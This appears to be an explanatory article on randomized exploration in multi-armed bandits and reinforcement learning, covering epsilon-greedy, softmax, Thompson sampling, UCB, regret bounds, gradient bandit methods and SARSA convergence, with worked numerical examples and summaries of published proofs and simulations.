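# Exploration and exploitation by randomized choice: epsilon-greedy, softmax and the weight given to high reward

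## The choice problem and the rules for randomizing

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among a fixed set of actions whose average rewards are unknown to the chooser. Each turn, the chooser takes one action, receives a reward that may vary from turn to turn, and does not learn what rewards the other actions would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, so the actions are also called arms. A gambler faces a row of machines, each with its own fixed odds, and wants to leave with as much money as possible. A doctor treating successive patients with rival drugs of unknown merit faces the same problem, as does a website editor choosing a headline for each new visitor.

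Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far, and exploration means taking another action to learn about it. A single choice can rarely do both. The right balance depends on how many choices remain, since anything learned from the last choice comes too late to use.

Researchers score a method by its regret, which *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) defines as the difference between the expected total reward of the best arm and that of the method. Regret has a simple breakdown. Call the difference between the best action's average reward and another action's average reward the gap of that other action. Then

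regret = sum over all actions of (gap × expected number of times the chooser takes the action).

Choosing an action with a gap of 0.7 ten times loses as much expected reward as choosing one with a gap of 0.2 thirty-five times. The total loss therefore depends on which actions a method explores as well as how often it explores.

### Greedy choice and how it goes wrong

All the rules below start from an estimated value for each action. The simplest estimate is the average of the rewards the action has produced so far. The chooser can update this average without storing every past reward. After the nth reward from an action, the new estimate is the old estimate plus (reward − old estimate) / n. Replacing 1/n with a constant such as 0.1 gives older rewards progressively less weight, which is useful when the odds of reward change gradually.

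Greedy choice always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and otherwise nothing, a second arm gives 1 nine times in ten, and the chooser begins by trying each arm once. With probability 0.5 × 0.1, or one time in twenty, the worse arm gives a reward and the better arm does not. The estimates are then 1 for the worse arm and 0 for the better one. The chooser now takes only the worse arm, because its average can fall towards 0.5 but can never reach 0 after one success. The better arm's estimate stays at 0 because the arm is never tried again, and the chooser loses 0.4 per turn on average. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives the same reason for the failure of greedy choice in general: the chooser may underestimate the best arm after a single pull and never pull it again.

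If a greedy chooser overestimates an action, it keeps taking that action and the disappointing rewards bring the average down, but if it underestimates one, it may stop taking it and never correct the estimate. One partial remedy is to start every estimate well above any plausible reward, so that even a greedy chooser tries all the actions as each one disappoints. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, warns that this is not enough when rewards are noisy, because a good action can have a run of bad luck, fall behind, and get no further trials. The chooser therefore needs a rule that makes it keep trying actions that currently look worse.

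### Epsilon-greedy and softmax

Epsilon-greedy does this with a coin toss. With probability 1 − ε the chooser takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it draws an action uniformly from all of them, the best-looking one included. With K actions, then,

- the action with the highest estimate has probability 1 − ε + ε/K;
- every other action has probability ε/K.

Take three actions, A, B and C, with estimated values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. At ε = 0.1 the chooser takes A 93.3% of the time and B and C 3.3% each. (Some versions draw the exploratory action only from the actions that are not currently best, which would give 90%, 5% and 5%.)

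Softmax selection, also called Boltzmann selection, grades the probabilities by the estimates. Writing Q(a) for the estimated value of action a and τ for a positive number, the temperature,

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / [sum over all actions b of exp(Q(b)/τ)].

Dividing the three estimates by a temperature of 0.2 gives 4, 3 and 0.5. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 1.6, which sum to 76.3, and each action's share of that sum is its probability. Halving the temperature doubles the exponents and strengthens the preference for the action with the highest estimate. A very high temperature makes the actions almost equally likely, and a temperature close to zero gives greedy choice.

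| Rule | A (0.8) | B (0.6) | C (0.1) | Average loss per choice, if the estimates are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.030 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.2 | 71.5% | 26.3% | 2.2% | 0.068 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.1% | 0.024 |

Epsilon-greedy tries the worst action, C, as often as the second best, B, even though B is a plausible alternative to A and C looks much worse. C accounts for more than three quarters of the loss. *Can large language models explore in-context?* calls the rule "fundamentally inefficient" because it doesn't direct exploration towards the better arms. Softmax at a temperature of 0.1 picks an action other than A on 12% of turns, against 6.7% for epsilon-greedy, but it loses less reward because nearly all of those turns go to B.

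That advantage depends on the estimates being roughly right. Suppose C is really the best of the three, and its estimate of 0.1 comes from a few unlucky early trials. If the other estimates don't change, an epsilon-greedy chooser tries C again after about 30 turns on average, while the softmax chooser at a temperature of 0.1 takes about 1,250. A chooser that weights past reward more strongly loses less reward to bad actions, but takes longer to discover that it has underrated a good one. Epsilon-greedy therefore has the advantage when estimates may be badly wrong and a bad action does little harm, while softmax looks better when the estimates are decent and the worst actions are very harmful.

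An ε of 0.1 means the same share of random turns whatever the size of the rewards, but the effect of a temperature depends on that size. If the chooser counts the same winnings in cents instead of dollars, every gap between estimates grows a hundredfold, and softmax at an unchanged temperature of 0.2 becomes effectively greedy. Adding the same amount to every estimate changes nothing under either rule. Some papers state softmax with the inverse of the temperature and call that inverse the learning rate, so a high learning rate means a strong preference for options that have yielded high rewards.

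If ε or τ is fixed, the loss in the last column of the table continues indefinitely, however much the chooser has learned. A common refinement is to start with a lot of randomness and reduce it as evidence accumulates. *A survey on multi-player bandits* reports that, with a suitable schedule for ε, regret grows more slowly than the number of choices made.

### Average reward and best single reward

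"Favour the actions that led to high reward" can mean two things. The estimated values above are average rewards, but a chooser could instead score each action by the highest single reward it has ever produced and use those scores in the same softmax formula.

In a simple example, a safe arm always pays 0.5, while a risky arm pays 1 one time in ten and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.1. Weighting by average reward, at a temperature of 0.2 and with accurate estimates, puts 88% of choices on the safe arm and earns about 0.45 per turn. If arms are instead scored by their best outcome, the risky arm scores 1 against 0.5 once it has paid. The same formula at the same temperature then puts 92% of choices on the risky arm and earns about 0.13 per turn. At a lower temperature, each rule chooses its higher-scoring arm more often, so weighting by average reward earns more and scoring by best outcome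 earns less.

More experience does not help the second chooser, because the best outcome it has seen from an arm can never fall. The chance that the risky arm has produced a reward at least once is 65% after ten trials and 90% after twenty-two. The method therefore favours actions with variable rewards, and favours them more the more often the chooser has tried them. It does suit one kind of task, where the chooser keeps only its best result, such as testing many prototypes to find one to manufacture. Ten draws from the risky arm give an expected best result of 0.65, compared with 0.5 from the safe arm. When every reward counts, as in a bandit problem, the average is the right quantity to weight.

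### Two rules that use uncertainty

The weakness that epsilon-greedy and softmax share, according to *Exploration and Exploitation*, is that they do not distinguish an action with a well-tested estimate from one with hardly any evidence behind it. Both rules treat an average of 0.6 over ten trials the same as an average of 0.6 over a thousand. To see how a chooser can use the amount of evidence, suppose that each action pays either 1 or 0, and that A has succeeded in 80 of 100 trials, B in 6 of 10 and C in 1 of 10.

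Thompson sampling turns each action's record into a probability distribution over its true success rate. For rewards of 0 or 1, the usual choice is the beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that depends only on the counts of successes and failures. The curve is narrow for A and wide for B and C. At each turn, the chooser draws a random success rate from each curve and takes the action with the highest draw. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) describes this as playing each action according to its probability of being the best. If the chooser starts by regarding all success rates as equally likely, B has the highest draw about 7% of the time on these records, and C almost never does. If B's average of 0.6 came from a thousand trials, B would almost never have the highest draw either. Exploration decreases as the curves narrow, without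 a preset schedule.

In upper confidence bound (UCB) methods, the chooser adds a bonus for lack of evidence to each estimate and takes the action with the highest total, without any randomness. In the standard version, UCB1, the total is Q(a) + c × √(ln t / N(a)), where t is the number of choices so far, N(a) is the number of times the chooser has taken action a, and c is √2 for rewards between 0 and 1. After the 120 trials above, the totals are 1.11 for A, 1.58 for B and 1.08 for C, so the chooser takes B. The totals can exceed 1, though a success rate cannot, because they serve only to rank the actions. If B went on averaging 0.6, it would get 28 more trials before A had the highest total again. The bonus of a neglected action grows slowly with the logarithm of t, so every action eventually gets another turn. Because plain UCB isn't random, every patient treated while results are delayed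 gets the same drug, whereas Thompson sampling goes on varying the treatment.

### Tasks with states

In a bandit problem, an action doesn't affect the situation the chooser faces next. In many other tasks, such as playing chess or finding a way through a maze, each action changes the situation, or state, and the reward may come much later. The same rules still apply, but with a separate estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for each action a in each state s. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so epsilon-greedy with epsilon at 0.1 and softmax with a temperature of 0.2, applied to these estimates, are both policies.

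Randomizing now affects the values the chooser learns as well as the reward it collects. Suppose a move leads to a state where the three available actions are worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The move is worth 0.8 if the chooser will act greedily there, 0.77 under epsilon-greedy at 0.1, and 0.73 under softmax at a temperature of 0.2. On-policy learning estimates the value of the policy the chooser follows, including its random actions, so it would arrive at 0.77 or 0.73, depending on the rule. Q-learning, the best-known alternative, uses the highest estimate in the next state and would arrive at 0.8 even while the chooser keeps exploring.

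Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. For action probabilities p it is −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one action is certain and, for three actions, reaches a maximum of about 1.10 when all are equally likely. In the worked example, epsilon-greedy has an entropy of 0.29, softmax at a temperature of 0.1 has 0.37, and softmax at 0.2 has 0.67. Softmax also has a justification that epsilon-greedy lacks, because among all policies it maximizes average estimated value plus temperature times entropy. At a temperature of 0.2 that total is 0.87 for softmax, 0.83 for epsilon-greedy and 0.80 for greedy choice. The temperature is therefore the amount of estimated reward the chooser will give up for an additional unit of entropy.

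The theory is harder when the problem has states. *Exploration and Exploitation* points out that rewards may be delayed, early estimates may not come from a random sample, and the estimates depend on one another, so designers typically have to test what works in practice.

### Origins

The oldest of these methods came from medicine. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, wrote from Yale's pathology department with research planning in mind, and argued that data, "however meagre", may properly guide an action that cannot wait for more. Accounts of the field's origin differ. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), calls Thompson's paper the first on the problem, while *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) traces the problem to the statistician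 Herbert Robbins, who in 1952 proposed following the current averages while forcing some trials of each arm. The softmax rule seems to go back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of how people choose. Epsilon-greedy appears in Christopher Watkins's 1989 work on Q-learning, though the idea is so simple that someone had probably used it before.

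## Repeated choices with fixed odds: proofs and simulations

Suppose one arm always pays 0.5, while a second pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. The second arm pays 0.2 more per turn on average. If a greedy chooser starts by trying each arm once, then with probability 0.3 the second arm pays nothing and the chooser takes the first arm on every later turn.

The full risk is higher, because the chooser can also abandon the better arm after a good start. It does so as soon as the arm's failures outnumber its successes. At a success rate of 0.7, the chance that this ever happens is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, if the chooser takes the better arm when the two are tied. The expected loss therefore settles at about 0.086 per turn, however long the choosing continues.

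Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε can't get stuck like this, but it loses at least ε/K times the sum of the gaps per turn, even once its estimates are perfect. For these two arms at ε = 0.1, that minimum is 0.01 per turn, which adds up to 100 by turn 10,000 and 10,000 by turn one million.

Under both rules, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of turns, which theorists call linear regret. Most proofs about bandits concern whether a method can do better than this, and by how much. The proofs below assume that each arm's odds stay fixed. Rewards set by an opponent require different methods.

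### The slowest possible growth

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit for any method that has low regret on every problem of a given kind. (The condition excludes methods such as always taking the first arm, which has no regret at all if the first arm happens to be the best.) As Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, state the result, such a method must in the long run take each inferior arm j an average of at least

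ln n / D(pⱼ‖p*)

times in n turns. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the rewards of arm j and those of the best arm. It is large when a few trials are enough to tell the two apart. If each reward is 1 or 0, and the success rates are p for the inferior arm and q for the best one, then D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The logarithm comes from the number of trials needed to reject an arm safely. Wrongly rejecting the best arm loses reward in proportion to the number of turns left, so over n turns the chooser must keep the chance of doing so to about 1/n. Each further trial of a doubtful arm cuts the chance of error by a roughly constant factor, so reaching 1/n takes a number of trials proportional to ln n.

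With success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the formula gives about 37 trials of the worse arm in 100,000 turns, for a loss of 11. With rates of 0.55 and 0.45, it gives about 570 trials and a loss of 57. A smaller gap between the rates increases the total loss, because the number of trials needed rises faster than the loss per trial falls.

Auer and colleagues showed that epsilon-greedy can also achieve logarithmic regret if ε falls at the right speed. On turn n they set

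ε = cK/(d²n), or 1 while that number is above 1,

where d is a positive number no larger than the smallest gap, and c is a constant (anything above 5 will do). The probability of taking a given inferior arm on turn n is then at most about c/(d²n). Since the sum of 1/n over n turns is about ln n, the total loss grows only logarithmically.

For the two arms at the start of this section, with d = 0.2 and c = 6, the chooser picks at random for the first 300 turns. After that ε is 300/n, which falls to 3% by turn 10,000. The proof requires so much early exploration that, counting only the random turns, the schedule's total loss is higher than that of a constant ε of 0.1 until about turn 15,000. By turn one million, the total loss is about 270 with the schedule and 10,000 with the constant ε.

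Choosing d is difficult because the gap depends on the averages that the chooser is trying to learn. If d is above the true gap, the chooser may stop exploring too soon, and the guarantee no longer holds. If the chooser sets d at a quarter of the gap to be safe, the purely random phase becomes sixteen times as long. UCB1, which adds a bonus for lack of evidence, does not require d. Auer and colleagues proved that its regret is at most 8 ln n divided by the gap, summed over the inferior arms, plus a small constant. For success rates of 0.55 and 0.45 over 100,000 turns, this bound is about 920, compared with 57 for Lai and Robbins's bound and 5,000 for random choice.

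### Softmax with one temperature for all arms

Softmax also needs a schedule for lowering its temperature. In *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) examined how fast it should fall and found that a schedule can easily be too slow and too fast at once. They worked with the inverse temperature, η, which rises as the temperature falls and choices become greedier.

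They first considered a chooser that already knows both averages exactly, so that only its randomness causes loss. With two arms whose averages differ by Δ, softmax picks the worse arm with probability 1/(1 + exp(ηΔ)). For the total loss, or regret, to grow only logarithmically, this probability must fall roughly as 1/t, where t is the turn, so η must rise at least about as fast as ln(tΔ²)/Δ. Their Proposition 1 shows that if η rises more slowly than this, regret grows faster than ln T/Δ, where T is the total number of turns.

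A real chooser has to learn the averages, which makes cooling too fast dangerous. If η is above 2 ln t from the first turn onwards, there is a problem on which softmax has linear regret (Theorem 1). The proof uses a problem of the same form as the one above, with a safe arm that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a better arm that gives 1 with probability 0.5 + Δ and 0 otherwise.

In an example with Δ = 0.2 again and η = 4 ln t, the chooser tries each arm once, and with probability 0.3 the better arm fails. Its estimate is then 0, against 0.5 for the safe arm, so softmax chooses the better arm on turn t with probability 1/(1 + exp(η/2)), which is 1/(1 + t²). That gives 1 in 10 on turn 3, 1 in 17 on turn 4 and 1 in 26 on turn 5. Summed over all turns from the third on, these probabilities come to less than 0.38, so after that failure the chance that the chooser never returns to the better arm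 is at least 0.62. The chance that the better arm fails on its first try and is never tried again is therefore at least 0.3 × 0.62, or nearly 19%. Under greedy choice it is 30%, so this much randomness helps only a little.

If η were only 2 ln t, the probability of a return on turn t would be 1/(1 + t). Those probabilities add up to infinity, so the chooser would be certain to go back eventually. The 2 in the theorem comes from the misleading difference of 0.5 between the two estimates.

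The lower limit on the inverse temperature depends on the true gap between the arms, and the upper limit depends on how misleading the early results can be. With a gap of 0.1 at turn 10,000, the lower limit is about 46 and the upper limit is about 18. Even with perfect estimates, the chooser would take the worse arm on 14% of turns at 18, compared with 1% at 46. For this gap, the lower limit exceeds the upper limit after about 300 turns, and the same eventually happens for any gap below 0.5.

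Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found a schedule that works despite these limits, because the ceiling applies only to schedules that exceed it from the beginning. The chooser holds η at 1, which is close to random choice when rewards lie between 0 and 1, for the first 16eK ln T/Δ² turns, then raises it to ln(tΔ²)/Δ. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million turns, the nearly random phase lasts about 120,000 turns, after which η jumps from 1 to about 71. Regret grows logarithmically, but the chooser must know both the gap and the number of turns in advance. They acknowledge that this amounts to exploring for a while and then committing, and they judge plain softmax no more effective than epsilon-greedy at keeping regret low.

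Their abstract claims somewhat more than their theorems prove. It calls this schedule nonmonotone and says that every monotone schedule leads to suboptimal behaviour, but the schedule as stated only rises. The theorems rule out schedules that exceed the ceiling from the first turn and schedules that stay too hot in the long run. They don't rule out a schedule that waits and then cools quickly, if the chooser somehow knows how long to wait.

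### Matching the noise to the evidence

An algorithm can also make a softmax choice, with exactly the same probabilities, by adding random noise to each arm's estimated value and choosing the arm with the highest total. For each arm, it draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(−ln u), which follows a Gumbel distribution. The noise is this result multiplied by the temperature.

In this form, softmax adds noise of the same size to every arm, regardless of how much evidence supports its estimate. Lowering the temperature shrinks the noise on all arms together, including those whose estimates are still unreliable.

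Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore replaced the common temperature with C/√N(a), where N(a) is the number of times the chooser has taken arm a and C is a constant. An average of N rewards typically misses the true value by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so the noise shrinks in proportion to the likely error. Suppose C is 0.5 and the better arm in the running example has failed on its only trial. As trials of the safe arm accumulate, its noise fades, but the chance of taking the better arm settles at about 31% per turn until the chooser tries it again. Under the schedule η = 4 ln t, that chance would be 1 in 10,000 by turn 100.

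The repaired rule, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, can be used without knowing the gap or the number of turns. Its regret grows with the square of ln T, slightly faster than the best possible rate. Setting C requires some idea of how noisy the rewards are, and the bound gets exponentially worse if the chooser underestimates the noise. The bound that holds for any gaps is 200σ√(KT) ln K, where σ measures the noise, and it is also very loose. For ten arms with rewards between 0 and 1, it exceeds the largest possible loss for about the first half a million turns.

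*Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (Gupta, Kong and colleagues, 2019) adds forced trials to ordinary softmax. The method alternates short phases of equal trials for every arm with much longer softmax phases, each roughly twice as long as the one before. During the softmax phases, η grows in proportion to √t and eventually far exceeds the ceiling of 2 ln t, but the forced trials keep correcting the estimates. Regret is of order K(ln T)^(1+α), where α is a positive number that the designer can make as small as desired.

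This looks better than the squared logarithm of Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, but the notation leaves out factors that do not depend on T. In the full theorem, one of these factors is 2 raised to an exponent that grows as the gap shrinks. With a gap of 0.1 and both of the method's exploration settings at 1, the exponent is about 4,400, and a smaller α increases it further. The theorem therefore gives no useful assurance for a run of realistic length. Gupta and colleagues' experiments on real datasets, in which very small amounts of forced exploration worked well, are better evidence for the method than the bound.

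### Softmax policies updated by gradient

Another family of methods keeps the softmax formula but does without average rewards. The chooser holds a number for each arm, its preference θ(a), and takes arm a with probability π(a) proportional to exp(θ(a)). After arm a pays a reward R, the chooser

- adds step size × (1 − π(a)) × R to the preference for arm a;
- subtracts step size × π(b) × R from the preference for every other arm b.

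On average, these changes move the preferences along the gradient, the direction that raises expected reward fastest, so the method is called the gradient bandit algorithm. In papers on this algorithm, "learning rate" means the step size, not the inverse temperature.

In the running example, a failed first trial of the better arm leaves every preference unchanged, because the reward is 0. Rewards from the safe arm raise its preference, but by less and less as its probability approaches 1. On average, an arm's preference changes by the step size times π(a) times the difference between the arm's average reward and the policy's. When the chooser takes the safe arm almost every time, the policy's average reward is close to 0.5, while the better arm's is 0.7. The preference for the better arm therefore still tends to rise, but very slowly.

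*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proved that with a small constant step size, the probability of choosing the best arm is certain to approach 1, provided no two arms have the same average reward. A later version corrected a mistake in the proof. No arm's probability can fall faster than about 1/t, so the chooser never stops trying any of them, and regret eventually grows only logarithmically. Mei and colleagues contrast this with the result on softmax over averages, where a fast schedule can make the chooser stop trying an arm after a few bad rewards.

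The step size in their proof again depends on the gap. For rewards no larger than 1, it is Δ²/(40K^1.5), where Δ is the smallest difference between the averages of any two arms. In the two-arm example, this is only about 0.00035, so a chooser that starts from even odds and moves at the average rate would need roughly 94,000 turns before it took the better arm 90% of the time.

Learning can be even slower if the chooser starts with a low probability of picking the best arm. Mei and colleagues proved that the chooser can lose at least 90% of the gap per turn for a period inversely proportional to that probability. In simulations with ten arms and a step size of 0.01, they started the best arm at a probability of 0.03 or 0.02. The chooser eventually settled on the best arm, but only after long stretches with almost no progress. Subtracting the running average reward from each new reward is a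 common way to speed up learning, but it slowed learning from these starts.

*Small steps no more* (2025) later proved that the method converges to the best arm with any constant step size. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extended this, under certain conditions, to policies that calculate preferences from features of the arms. Convergence may take a very long time, however, and these results give little information about the loss along the way. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) bounded the regret over a given number of turns, but only for a step size that is small relative to the square of the smallest gap, divided by the largest gap, a requirement he calls "disappointing".

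### When greedy choice is enough

Greedy choice fails in the running example because the safe arm's rewards carry no information about the other arm. In many problems the arms are related, so learning about one helps with the rest. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when this makes deliberate exploration unnecessary. Their greedy chooser starts with a list of possible reward functions, one of which is true. Each function assigns an average reward to every arm. Each turn, the chooser finds the function that best fits all the rewards so far and takes the arm with the highest average reward under that function.

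Success depends on whether the list contains a "decoy", a false function that ranks an inferior arm first but gives the correct average reward for that arm. A chooser that adopts a decoy takes that arm, receives the average reward it expected, and never gets evidence that the function is wrong.

Suppose a shop can offer free delivery or not, and can show a banner or not, which gives four arms. The true effect of delivery is to add 0.6 to the reward when it is on and subtract 0.6 when it is off, and the banner adds or subtracts 0.2 in the same way. The best arm has both on and has a reward of 0.8, while delivery without the banner gives 0.4. A false function might instead give delivery an effect of 0.3 and the banner an effect of −0.1. Under this function, the best arm is delivery without the banner, with a reward of 0.4, which is also that arm's true reward. If unlucky early results lead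 the shop to this function, it will leave the banner off and see no results that reveal the error.

Slivkins and colleagues proved that greedy choice has at most logarithmic regret if the true function has no decoy on the list, whatever data the chooser starts with. If there is a decoy and the chooser starts with one trial of each arm, it has some chance of getting stuck on the decoy forever, which makes regret linear. The proof guarantees only that this chance is above zero, and it can be very small. A designer with a short horizon might reasonably accept that risk.

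Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in almost all problems where rewards are a linear or polynomial function of an arm's features, as in the shop, and in almost all problems where the chooser knows only that similar arms give similar rewards. One exception is a version of the running example in which the chooser knows that the two averages add up to 1.2. The chooser can then infer from the safe arm's 0.5 that the other arm averages 0.7, so greedy choice succeeds.

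Greedy choice does better when circumstances vary. In a contextual bandit the chooser sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's test results or a visitor's location. If the reward is a linear function of this information and the information varies enough, the chooser gets the data it needs to learn the whole function, whatever it chooses. In theory even tiny random variations are enough, although smaller ones give weaker guarantees. If we assume only that similar cases have similar rewards, decoys are common again. Slivkins and colleagues also point out that greedy choice deserves little credit for its successes, because almost any method succeeds where no decoy exists, as long as it stops taking an arm once it is confident of the arm's average reward and that another arm is better.

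Having many good arms also helps greedy choice, because a chooser that wrongly abandons the best arm loses little if others are nearly as good. Earlier proofs cited by Slivkins and colleagues show that greedy choice can have sublinear regret when the arms' averages are spread evenly and there are many more arms than the square root of the number of turns (well over 100 arms for 10,000 turns).

### Simulations with tuned rules

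Simple randomization often does very well in simulations, although the proofs make it look poor unless the chooser knows the gap. Auer and colleagues compared their decaying epsilon-greedy rule with variants of UCB on seven problems with two or ten arms, running each method 100 times for 100,000 turns. Epsilon-greedy almost always won at its best setting. The main exceptions were two of the ten-arm problems, where it wasted turns on many inferior arms. But no value of c worked reasonably well on all seven problems, so they searched for a good value on each one, and they set d to the true gap. Performance usually deteriorated quickly when c was wrong. UCB1-Tuned, which accounts for how much each arm's rewards vary, came close to the best epsilon-greedy results in most cases without such a search, though Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it.

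Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, ran a broader comparison of six methods. They used 2, 5, 10 or 50 arms and rewards with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.1 or 1, for twelve settings. They ran each setting 1,000 times, with 1,000 turns per run, and drew new average rewards uniformly between 0 and 1 for each run. Epsilon and the temperature stayed constant within a run, and all estimates started at an optimistic 1. For each setting, they chose the parameter values that gave each method its lowest regret.

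Softmax had the lowest regret in nine of the twelve settings, usually with epsilon-greedy close behind. UCB1-Tuned beat softmax in the other three, which combined the noisiest rewards with 2, 5 or 10 arms. UCB methods did badly with 50 arms, perhaps because their bonuses stayed large. If UCB1 has tried each of 50 arms 20 times by turn 1,000, every arm still has a bonus of 0.83, nearly as large as the whole range of the averages, so UCB1 has barely begun to favor the arms with the best averages.

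These are the total losses of softmax with ten arms, as Kuleshov and Precup report them. Choosing at random would lose about 409.

| Temperature | Reward noise 0.01 | Reward noise 0.1 | Reward noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 4.3 | 12.6 | 118.7 |
| 0.001 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 112.6 |
| 0.005 | 4.2 | 11.0 | 110.3 |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 101.9 |
| 0.05 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 87.9 |
| 0.1 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 95.4 |

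The best temperature is about fifty times as high for the noisiest rewards as for the least noisy. When a single trial gives an accurate estimate, the chooser can favour the leading arm very strongly, but when rewards are noisy it has to keep trying other arms for longer. The temperature of 0.05 that works best with noisy rewards loses almost five times as much as the best setting when rewards have little noise. Across all the methods, Kuleshov and Precup estimate that a badly chosen parameter worsens performance by roughly 20% on average, and by much more in some cases.

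All three of the best temperatures are lower than Theorem 1 of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues seems to allow. A temperature of 0.001 is an inverse temperature of 1,000, while the theorem's ceiling at turn 1,000 is about 14. The theorem shows only that such a chooser has linear regret on at least one problem, so these results don't contradict it. With a noise level of 0.01, the bad luck that the proof relies on hardly ever happens, and the optimistic starting values give further protection.

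Tuning accounts for much of the remaining difference. Kuleshov and Precup selected each temperature by running softmax on problems with the same number of arms, noise, spread of averages and 1,000 turns as the final comparison. The chosen temperature therefore reflected the typical gaps and the horizon. This is close to the knowledge that the proofs require for softmax and epsilon-greedy to do well, and a chooser facing an unfamiliar problem wouldn't have it. The standard form of UCB1 has no parameter to tune, so it can't benefit in the same way.

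The length of the runs also affects how the methods compare. Kuleshov and Precup kept epsilon and the temperature constant because an earlier study had found no practical advantage in reducing them. In the two-arm example above, the decaying schedule needed about 15,000 turns to overtake a constant ε of 0.1, so a test of 1,000 turns would have favoured the constant too. Short runs also understate the harm from rare failures. If, in one run out of a hundred, a rule locks onto an arm that is worse by 0.2 per turn, that adds only 2 to its average regret over 1,000 turns, which is hard to detect among the other differences between methods. Over a million turns it adds 2,000, and the loss in the unlucky run is 200,000.

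## Choices with delayed consequences: proofs and simulations

In a bandit problem, one random choice is enough to test an arm. In a task with states, the reward may come only after a long series of correct actions, and a chooser that randomizes each step separately has to complete the series by luck. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each, any mistake sends the chooser back to the start, and only the full sequence earns a reward. A chooser that picks both actions with equal probability succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about a million, and each additional step doubles the expected number of attempts.

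Epsilon-greedy can be far slower. Suppose the final reward is 1 but each of the 20 correct actions carries a penalty of 0.01. The full sequence is worth 0.8, but until the chooser has completed it once, it sees only the penalties. The greedy action is therefore wrong at every step, and the chooser must deviate from it 20 times in a row. With ε at 0.1, each deviation has a probability of 0.05, so the probability of the full sequence is 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. Softmax at a temperature of 0.2 would succeed once in two or three million attempts, because a penalty of 0.01 barely changes its probabilities. Giving more weight to past reward slows the search here because the early rewards are all higher for the wrong actions.

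The comparison reverses once the chooser has a policy that nearly works. If the greedy action is already correct at 18 of the 20 steps, epsilon-greedy gets all 20 right in about one attempt in 1,000, while uniform choice still does so in only about one in a million.

Rewarding the learner for choosing randomly doesn't solve the problem either. *StaQ* (2025) describes a learner that receives a bonus for the entropy of its policy. It was tested on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The learner started close to uniform choice and saw no reward, so it had only the bonus to maximize and settled on uniform choice. A uniform policy then ran for 5 million steps and never reached the goal.

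### Greedy in the limit

SARSA(0) is a standard method of on-policy learning. After taking action a in state s, the chooser receives a reward r, arrives in state s′ and picks its next action a′. It then updates one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α is the step size, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The update uses the action the chooser really takes next, random or not. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, gave two conditions under which SARSA(0) nevertheless finds the best policy:

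- the chooser tries every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often;
- its policy becomes greedy in the limit.

Under these conditions, the estimates converge to the values of the best policy, and the chooser's behaviour converges to that policy, with probability 1. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. It also assumes that the chooser can get from any state to any other.

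Epsilon-greedy meets the conditions if ε = c/n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to state s and c is between 0 and 1. Softmax meets them if the inverse temperature is ln n(s) divided by the difference between the highest and lowest estimates in that state. With K actions, this setting keeps the probability of each action at or above 1/(K × n(s)). Since the sum of 1/n over all n is infinite, the chooser never stops trying any action.

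The theorem does not bound how long this takes. In the 20-step task with costs, an epsilon-greedy chooser with c close to 1 makes the correct first move on attempt n with probability about 1/(2n). After a million attempts, it has made that move about seven times and the correct second move about once. Each further step lengthens the delay so much that making all 20 correct moves would take far more than the 10²⁶ attempts needed under a constant ε.

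Each state needs its own counter so that ε stays high in states the chooser has rarely reached. If the chooser instead used a single ε of 1/n in every state on attempt n, and the greedy action were wrong at both of the first two steps, the chance of correcting both would be 1/(4n²). Those chances add up to only about 0.41 over infinitely many attempts, so the chooser would probably never reach the third step.

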